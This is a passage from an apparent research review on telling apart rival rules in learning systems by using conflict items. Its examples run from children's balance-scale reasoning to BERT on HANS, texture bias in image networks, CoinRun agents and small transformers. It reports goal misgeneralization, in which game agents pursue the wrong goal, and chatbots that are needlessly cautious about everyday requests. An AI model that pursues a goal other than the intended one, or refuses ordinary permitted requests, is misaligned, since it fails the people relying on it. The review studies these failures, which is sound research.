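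The two sets of data also differed on distance items. In the paper data, torque difference had no clear effect within any group. In the online data, the children who usually answered these items correctly did better when the difference was larger, which neither Rule II nor addition predicts.

It is unclear whether the time limit and rewards made the children behave differently, because the online children were also younger on average and most had practised the game a lot. The results from the paper test were not purely rule-like either. On conflict-distance items, even the group that mostly relied on weight gave more correct answers as the torque difference grew.

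Hofman and colleagues also fitted a graded rule to each child separately:

θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd

Here Δw is the difference in the number of weights between the two sides, Δd is the difference in distance, and α is the importance of weight, from 0 to 1. The child answers "balance" if θ is within *C* of zero, where *C* is a threshold specific to that child, and otherwise picks the side indicated by the sign of θ. In the paper version of the test, 36% of the children had an α of 1, so their answers to conflict items depended only on weight. Another 2.4% relied only on distance, and the rest gave the two cues roughly equal importance. Online, only 4.2% relied on weight alone. The values of α did not form a single cluster, as they should have if children differed only in degree, so Hofman and colleagues concluded that the graded model needs some rules as well.

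However, this formula can imitate several rules exactly. With *C* = 0, it gives the same answers as Rule I when α = 1 and the same answers as addition when α = 0.5. On the scale with five pegs and up to five weights, α = 0.9 and *C* = 0.05 reproduce Rule II on all 625 problems. A lead of one weight adds 0.9 to θ and the largest opposing lead in distance subtracts only 0.4, so distance matters only when the weights are equal. The group with α = 1 may therefore include children who gave distance a little importance, and no set of answers to these problems could distinguish them from children who follow Rule II as a chain of decisions.

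### Testing a network that always gives the same answer

A network with fixed connections and no randomness can mix rules only by following different rules on different items. The five-peg scale has 100 distance items, few enough to test them all. The distance difference is 1 in 40 of them, 2 in 30, 3 in 20 and 4 in 10. A network that is right only when the difference is at least 3 probably has a graded rule with a threshold. If a network is instead right only when each side has four or five weights, it will be right on 40% of the items at every distance difference, which looks like random switching unless the items are also sorted by the number of weights.

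With a language model, the investigator can also reword the same problems. If the wording selects one of two rules, changing it should affect the model's answers whether the difference in distance is small or large. If the model has a graded rule, a new wording might only change how large the difference must be before the model uses distance. A hysteresis test makes sense here only if all the items are in one conversation, so that earlier questions and answers are part of the input for the next item.

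Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the investigator can also ask the same question many times. An even split between "left" and "balance" doesn't show that the model has two rules, because a single calculation that gives each answer a probability of 50% would produce the same result. The split is more informative when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The investigator can then sort the responses by the procedure they describe and check whether the answers fit it, much as Siegler sorted his timings by what the children reported. Response times are less useful, because many networks perform the same number of steps for every item.

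The output values contain more information than the final answers. In Schapiro and McClelland's scoring, a "left" output of 0.40 and one of 0.65 both count as "balance", while 0.70 counts as "left side down". Plotting the output against the distance difference shows whether the output rises smoothly or jumps, even where the answer stays the same. A sharp jump fits either a change of rule or a steep graded rule. A smooth rise rules out complete switching at a single point, but it could come from either one graded rule or two procedures whose results the network adds together, as happens in some transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

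## Which cue do language, vision and game-playing models follow when cues conflict?

The balance-scale networks learned to use weight before distance because most of their training problems had equal distances. Larger models' training data has similar gaps. In photographs, for example, an animal's outline and its fur nearly always indicate the same answer, so a network can score well by using either. Conflict items, on which the two cues disagree, can show which one it uses.

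### Sentences that share the same words

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. These two rules give different answers when the nouns in the premise are swapped, because "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

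*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 such pairs built around three heuristics. The models tested had been trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The table shows how often each heuristic gave the right answer in MNLI when it applied, and how well the language model BERT did on HANS.

| Heuristic: a premise entails | Item on which it fails: premise / hypothesis | Right in MNLI | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
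|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 89% | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 95% | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 95% | 98% | 16% |

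BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test and averaged about 55% over the six HANS categories. Its pattern of HANS scores was nearly the same as that of a model that always answers "entailment", though such a model would do badly on MNLI. Guessing would give a similar HANS average, but it would score about 50% in every category, which BERT did not.

The three heuristics are nested. Lexical overlap predicts "entailment" on every HANS item, while the subsequence heuristic does not apply to the items in the first row. BERT got most of those wrong too, so neither of the narrower heuristics can explain all its errors. Lexical overlap doesn't fit perfectly either, because BERT got 39% right on one type of lexical-overlap item, in which the premise mentions two people joined by "and". It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

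McCoy and colleagues controlled for several other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical pattern. When they tested people, online workers scored 76% and three linguists averaged 97%, so the items were harder than they look. But unlike the models, the workers did about equally well whether or not the heuristic gave the right answer.

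Training data seems to have been the main cause. Only 261 pairs in MNLI contradicted the lexical overlap rule. About half of those had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on all six categories.

They then left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT still got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any. It did much worse on passive sentences. When the added data included only passives that entailed the hypothesis, or only passives that didn't, BERT got 0% on the kind left out. It had apparently learned to give all passives the same answer, a new heuristic that a test on familiar sentence types would have missed.

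### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer, which produces the answer.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI test. On the lexical-overlap items where the heuristic fails, they scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%. On subject-object swaps alone, they scored between 0% and 66%. Sampling error cannot explain the spread from 5% to 55%, because each HANS category has 5,000 items, which gives a score of 28% a margin of error of about one percentage point.

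A single run could therefore have led to very different conclusions about BERT. But some findings were more stable. No run got more than 4% of the conflicting passives or 14% of the conflicting subsequence items right.

The runs may also fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that did badly lie in separate "basins", meaning that gradually changing the connection strengths of a run in one group into those of a run in the other would produce intermediate networks that make more errors.

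Researchers still use HANS. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies it to a Llama 2 language model trained on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores only 9.5% on the conflicting lexical-overlap items after ordinary training. A method that finds shortcuts and trains against them raised this to an average of 54% over three runs, while the MNLI score fell by less than a point. But the runs varied by about 19 points, so the method doesn't reliably remove the heuristic.

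### Knowing a cue and using it

A model might follow the simpler cue because it never learned to detect the other one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, designed a test to rule this out. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the", to make 20 tasks. In each task, a model learns to sort sentences into two groups, and both features always predict the same group in training.

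In one task, every training sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while sentences in the second group have neither feature. One test sentence is "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children". Its main verb ends in "-ing" but it doesn't contain "the", so the model's answer shows which feature it used.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each feature alone, and excluded results where it could not. They also built the test sentences from different templates, so that a model could not succeed by recognising templates it had already seen. They then scored each model on a scale from −1 (always follows the surface feature) to 1 (always follows the linguistic feature).

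The models were versions of RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT, pretrained on different amounts of text. Most could detect both kinds of feature, but those pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words often used the linguistic feature, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. The result also depended on which surface feature was tested, as most models ignored sentence length but strongly favoured title-style capitalisation.

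A few training examples on which the features disagreed could change which feature a model followed. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when such examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models with the least pretraining never switched completely. A model that fails on conflict items may therefore still be able to detect the right cue, and its choice of cue depends on its pretraining as well as on the task's own data.

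### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches of an image, and had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of these networks, ResNet-50, classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

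The test had 1,280 such images from 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues made them only from objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised when shown separately, so a network did not choose texture simply because it could not recognise the shape. They told human participants that there was no right answer.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Answers that matched neither cue were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

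Geirhos and colleagues then made a new training set by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so its design didn't force it to use texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that these images favoured texture. The texture covered both the object and the background, and often included colour and parts of outlines. A "clock" texture, for instance, could contain recognisable bits of clocks. People had also answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

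Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

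| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture but lost most of it when they disrupted local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They also found that cue use depends on the task, with networks trained on medical images relying more on colour and those trained on satellite and aerial images relying more on texture.

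These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the two tests measure different things. A conflict item shows which cue a system follows when the cues disagree, while removing a cue shows whether the system can still answer correctly without it. On the balance scale, people using Rule I and people using Rule II both follow weight on every conflict item. But if a problem has more weight and more distance on the left, making the weights equal removes the weight cue. Someone using Rule I then says that the beam will balance, while someone using Rule II uses distance and still answers correctly.

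A network could classify by texture in every conflict and still recognise objects by shape once the texture is gone. Removing one cue can hide how important it is if another cue can take its place, so Burgert and colleagues also removed cues two at a time. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

Their comparison of texture with local shape has a weakness, because they removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The networks can clearly use more than texture, but it is less certain that they need local shape much more than texture.

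### A coin at the end of the level

Conflict tests can also show which goal a game-playing program, or agent, has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agents for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

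In the test, the coin was placed at random. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills in the new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

Counting coins isn't enough to show which rule an agent follows, because an agent heading for the end of the level will run into some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, compared its trained agent with a baseline agent. The trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.5%, a small difference that could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. Without the baseline, the 59% might have suggested that the trained agent was pursuing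 the coin but often failing.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which was next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by replacing the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so "move right" fits its behavior better than "go to the wall". However, the component of the agent that estimated future reward from each position gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An investigator who looked only at those estimates would have wrongly chosen "go to the wall".

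As with the sentence tasks, a few training examples that separated the cues helped a lot. Agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location until the goal could appear across quite a large region.

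Some conflicts have no correct answer. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour. This can't be judged a mistake, because following either colour or shape would have earned the reward in training.

### Everyday questions with a hidden requirement

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, which fits the short distance but not the purpose of the trip, because the car has to be there.

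*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answer "drive" is also ambiguous. A model might give it because the task requires the car, or because it always chooses the more cautious option. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. A model that notices the requirement should change its answer, while one that always chooses the cautious option should not. The two versions differed by at most two words in length, and human raters had to agree on the right answer to each.

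The table shows how often people and four of the ten models chose the cautious option:

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the first column but fourth on the difference between the columns, because it was often cautious when it had no reason to be. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real requirement. The human figures slightly overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

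HANS already has a check of this kind, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get every conflict item right but fail the half of the test where the heuristic gives the correct answer.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose exact answer probabilities they could read. The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. A graded rule would produce this pattern. If the need for the car determined the answer, the models would favour driving at every distance.

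Six of the seven models wrongly chose walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and might behave differently if allowed to reason first.

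Prompts can change the results. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. It also mentioned in every trial that the car had to be there, which makes it less likely that it was just saying "drive" out of habit. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was right in 0 or 6 of 20 trials, depending on the version, and only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there. A diagnosis of a chatbot therefore applies to the model together with its prompt. Improvements also need to be checked on paired questions, because one prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on a broader set of questions with hidden requirements but did not make it better at telling the paired questions apart.

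*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The requests included numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go ahead 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and 8.8% for the weakest model. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already caused failures, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Because every request was impossible, the test also can't detect a model that objects too readily.

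Some models recognised the trap and continued anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86% of the cases where it recognised one. Models could often supply the relevant facts when Wu and colleagues asked about them without the original task. RoBERTa had shown a similar gap between detecting a feature and using it.

These results are hard to compare directly with those from 2019, because BERT was trained on one narrow task and these models are general assistants, but the typical error has changed. BERT nearly always followed the misleading cue, whereas in the paired test the five strongest models missed a real requirement at most 4% of the time and more often acted on one that wasn't there. Models still had more trouble when something had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash example. On the broader set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% on requirements of this kind and 82% to 93% on other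 kinds.

### A stated rule against a familiar one

A model may also apply a similar rule from training instead of the one in its instructions. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to apply arithmetic rules to sets of three numbers, then tested it on new rules stated in the prompt. Suppose the model was trained to take the larger of x + y and y + z, and the new rule is to add the two sums. If the question is whether the result is above zero, the numbers 5, 1 and −9 distinguish the rules, because the trained rule gives 6 and the new one gives −2.

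For each new rule, Lai and colleagues found the training rule that most often gave the same answers, using two different sets of training rules. On questions where the new rule and the training rule agreed, training raised accuracy by 28 to 30 percentage points. Where they disagreed, accuracy rose by 13 points with one set and fell by 2 with the other. Much of the apparent improvement on new rules could therefore come from answers that the training rules also give, although the 13-point gain suggests that the model sometimes learned to apply the new rule.

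### Balance problems for current models

Some tests of models that accept both images and text include balance problems, but a correct answer does not necessarily show which rule a model follows. In *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), models did well at predicting what happens to a balance scale with unequal weights. If the distances are equal, this is one of Siegler's weight items, which all four of his rules answer correctly. The models had trouble with a seesaw problem that required working out how sliding backwards would change the leverage.

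*PhysicsMind* (2026) also includes questions about levers, and in one version of the test the prompt names the torque balance law as the main guideline for the answer. That version can show whether a model applies the law when told to, but not which rule it would follow otherwise. To test that, an investigator would have to leave the law out of the prompt and include some of the 52 problems on which adding weight and distance gives the wrong answer.

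## Which algorithm has a network learned when several fit its training data?

In small tasks such as the balance scale, researchers can write each rival rule as an algorithm, a procedure precise enough for a computer to run. By contrast, nobody can say exactly what a chatbot would answer if it judged every trip by distance alone. Several studies have written out the rival algorithms for small transformers trained from scratch on data that more than one algorithm fits.

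### Counting brackets or checking that they nest

A sequence of brackets is properly nested if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, as in (())(). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to accept or reject such sequences. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and let n be the length of the whole sequence. Two rules fit the training data:

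- **Counting:** accept the sequence if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** accept it if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The table also includes a cruder rule that some networks turned out to follow, which accepts any sequence that starts with an opening bracket.

| Sequence | Counting | Nesting | First symbol | Kind used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Yes |
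| ((() | Reject | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| ))() | Reject | Reject | Reject | Yes |
|)(() | Accept | Reject | Accept | No |
| )(() | Accept | Reject | Reject | No |

The training set had 200,000 different sequences of up to 40 brackets, and each network saw all of them five times. Half the sequences satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and the other half satisfied neither. In ordinary random data, the rules would have disagreed on some sequences. Among random sequences of 20 brackets that are not properly nested, about one in six has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues removed such sequences from the training data and tested the networks on 1,000 of them, all of which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

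The 270 trained transformers had one, two or three layers. Each got at least 99% of new sequences right when they were of the same kind as the training data. On the 1,000 test sequences, 66 networks accepted everything, as the counting rule would. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the sequences, but only three of those rejected all 1,000.

Eighteen networks followed the first-symbol rule. They rejected about 55% of the test sequences because about 55% begin with a closing bracket. The 18 networks gave nearly identical answers to individual sequences, so they were not guessing, although their score could easily be mistaken for it. Some deeper networks also scored about 55% at some point in training, but Li and colleagues checked their individual answers and found that these networks were not following the first-symbol rule.

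The first-symbol rule would get only about 75% of the training sequences right, so these 18 networks must do something else on familiar sequences. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, the diagnostic items correctly identified the rule the networks follow on the test sequences, but the networks don't follow it everywhere.

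As with HANS, the test also needs items with the opposite answer, since otherwise a network that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Networks tended to reject the test sequences at the start of training, before they had learned either rule, but fully trained networks also accepted new, properly nested sequences.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks fall into distinct groups, each with its own rule. This fits the one-layer networks well, which all either counted or used the first symbol. But about 130 of the 180 deeper networks rejected between 10% and 90% of the test sequences, which neither main rule predicts. Sorting these networks' answers by the number of misplaced closing brackets, for example, might show whether they were applying a partial or graded version of the nesting rule.

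None of the one-layer networks learned to nest, and two-layer networks leaned towards nesting more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the connection strengths during training, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but the others towards counting. If weight decay favours simple solutions, which rule is simpler depends on the network. Changing the random seed often moved the test score by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

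### Moving the first verb or the main verb

An English speaker turns "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by moving "do", the auxiliary (helping verb) of the main clause, to the front: "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A simpler rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In a short sentence such as "The zebra does chuckle", both rules move the same word.

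The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that distinguish these rules, yet all learn the correct one, so they must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on data that also lacked such questions to see which rule they would learn.

The test sentences had a different auxiliary in each clause, so the first word of the question was enough to identify the rule. McCoy and colleagues scored only that word because the networks often cut the rest of the question short or confused similar words. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, so that a network could not choose by grammatical number.

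McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and trained each design from 100 different starting points. Details with no obvious connection to grammar made a large difference. One design, the GRU, can look back at earlier words either by position alone or by position and content. The typical network moved the main auxiliary 78% of the time with position alone, but only 17% of the time with both. Another design, the LSTM, moved the main auxiliary 5% of the time. This rose to 43% when the researchers limited the size of the numbers it could store, possibly because the limit made it harder to count words and so to keep track of which auxiliary came first. In a third design, the rate ranged from 17% to 90% when only the starting point changed.

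Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence tended to follow the structural rule in both this task and a second one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need such trees built into its design to learn grammar as people do, at least if it has only text to learn from.

#### What the rest of the training data can do

Later work found that ordinary transformers can learn the structural rule from suitable data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers both to turn statements into questions and to repeat statements unchanged. The two rules gave the same answer on every question example, but the statements to be repeated could include a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak".

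Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned to move the main auxiliary. When all the repeated statements were like this, the networks strongly favoured moving it. Repeating a statement gives no direct evidence about how to form a question, but Qin and colleagues argue that it teaches the network to use sentence structure. To predict "do" after "who don't fly", the network has to connect it to "newts", several words earlier. An investigator who searched the training data only for questions that separate the rules would find none, and could not predict which rule the network would learn.

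When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, some networks settled on one rule and others kept swinging between them. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 training steps and measured the average change in accuracy from one to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t on sentences that separate the rules, and |T| is the number of checkpoints, about 150 in a full run. A single switch from 0% to 100% gives a TV of 0.67 percentage points, while swings of 20 points between consecutive checkpoints give a TV of 20 points.

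Runs with a low TV ended at either 100% or 0%. When 10% of the repeated statements had no clause in the middle, the stable runs split between the two rules, so the seed determined which rule a network learned. In an unstable run, the diagnosis depends on when training stopped. Accuracy on familiar sentences remained steady throughout and was the same for every seed, so it showed none of these differences.

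Stable networks do not always learn a general rule, though. Qin and colleagues varied the number of grammatical structures in the repeated statements. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks moved the main auxiliary only in sentences whose structures they had seen before. With between five and 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general rule of moving the main auxiliary. On a test with only familiar structures, the networks with the least varied training would have appeared to have learned this rule too.

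### Remembered tasks or general regression

Language models can work out a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their connections. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a task in which each prompt has its own hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example gives eight inputs, x, and an output, y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying each input by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it.

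During training, w always came from a fixed set of M lists, each of which counts as one task. A network could remember all M tasks and work out which of them best fits the prompt. The best way to do this is to estimate w as a weighted average of the remembered lists:

ŵ = Σᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²) ÷ Σᵢ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that list i would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. Lists that fit badly get almost no weight. The alternative is ridge regression, which ignores the remembered tasks and estimates w from the prompt alone:

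ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table of the inputs so far, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best method if w could be any list drawn from a normal distribution, including one the network has never seen.

Suppose there is only one input, the training tasks were y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10) from a new task, y = 5x. The memorising algorithm estimates a slope of 3, the closest slope from training, and will never go higher however many examples it is given. Ridge regression estimates 25/5.25, or 4.76, and gets closer to 5 with more examples. If the examples come from the training task y = 3x instead, the memorising algorithm estimates 3 and ridge regression estimates 2.86. Unlike the two bracket rules, then, these algorithms do not fit the training data equally well. Memorising is slightly more accurate on the training tasks,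 so a network that fully minimised its training error would memorise.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks' errors closely matched those of the memorising algorithm, and the networks did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the network away from ridge regression below this threshold and closer to it above, even though memorising would have reduced the training error in the latter case.

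Raventós and colleagues also tested networks on tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks. At the halfway point, a network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the memorising algorithm, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. To test whether a network with too many tasks to remember just stores them imprecisely, they blurred each remembered task in the memorising algorithm by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the blurred version.

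### A blend of four algorithms

Networks between the two extremes can be described as a blend. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training set used between 4 and 2,048 chains.

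Park and colleagues wrote down four algorithms for predicting the next symbol. Each uses either how often each symbol occurs (unigrams) or how often one symbol follows another (bigrams). Each also either estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone, which they call inference, or looks for the training chains that best fit the prompt, which they call retrieval.

| Algorithm | Probability that the next symbol is j |
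|---|---|
| Unigram inference | (number of times j occurs) ÷ (length of prompt) |
| Bigram inference | (1 + number of times j follows i) ÷ (k + number of earlier times i occurs) |
| Unigram retrieval | Average over training chains, weighted by how well each fits the symbol frequencies |
| Bigram retrieval | Average over training chains, weighted by how well each fits the steps from symbol to symbol |

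Here i is the last symbol in the prompt and k is the number of possible symbols. Suppose there are only two symbols and the prompt is ABABABA. Unigram inference gives B a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Bigram inference gives it (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 80%, because B followed each of the three earlier As.

Two tests separate the algorithms. Shuffling the prompt keeps the symbol frequencies but destroys the order, so it disrupts only the bigram algorithms. To test for retrieval, Park and colleagues gave the network prompts from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training chains and with an equal number of new random chains. If the network uses retrieval, its predictions should be closer to the training chains than to the random ones.

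They then described each network as a weighted blend:

p_network(x) ≈ Σₐ wₐ pₐ(x), with every wₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ wₐ = 1

Here pₐ(x) is the list of probabilities that algorithm a gives for the next symbol after prompt x, and wₐ is the algorithm's weight. The chosen weights minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. Park and colleagues used 300 chains to fit them.

With only two algorithms, A and B, the best weight for A has a simple formula:

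w = Σ (p − p_B)(p_A − p_B) ÷ Σ (p_A − p_B)²

The sums run over all the predictions, and p is the network's probability. If w comes out below 0 or above 1, it is set to 0 or 1, respectively. When A and B agree, p_A − p_B is zero and the prediction adds nothing to either sum, so only diagnostic items affect the weight. The items on which the algorithms differ most have the most influence.

#### What a weight of 0.5 means

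Suppose that on every prompt, algorithm A gives the symbol X a probability of 0.9 and algorithm B gives it 0.1. Three very different networks would get a weight of 0.5 for A:

| What the network does | Its probability for X | Weight for A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs A and B and averages their results | Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses A for half of the prompts and B for the rest | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
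| Runs neither and always gives 0.5 | Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The large error identifies the network that switches between algorithms. Distinguishing the averaging network from the one that always gives 0.5 requires prompts on which A's and B's probabilities don't average to 0.5. If A gives X a probability of 0.7 and B still gives 0.1, the averaging network will give 0.4 and the other will still give 0.5.

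A weight of 0.5 therefore means that the blend closest to the network's probabilities lies halfway between the two algorithms. It does not mean that half of the network's connections run A, that the network uses A half of the time, or that half of its answers match A's. A weight of 0.51 gives X a probability of 0.508, so if the network has to give only its most likely symbol, it will agree with A on every prompt. As in McClelland's balance-scale network, a gradual change can look sudden in the final answers.

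The best fit among a list of candidate rules may still be a poor one. In the Markov-chain networks, the remaining error was small, around 0.001, and was highest where a network was changing from one algorithm to another. When Park and colleagues added four arbitrary algorithms to the list, such as one that always predicts the same symbol, these got weights close to zero.

#### How the blend changed during training

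A network trained on 64 chains shifted from unigram inference to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly moved towards bigram retrieval, which predicts the training chains better. Its error on those chains fell smoothly throughout training, but its performance on new chains improved suddenly and later got worse.

Park and colleagues predicted this rise and fall using weights fitted only on the training chains, which tests the blend better than a close fit to the data used to choose the weights. But the networks always did slightly better on new chains than the blend predicted. The weights may depend on the prompt, with the network relying more on retrieval when a sequence is familiar.

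### Predicting the weights

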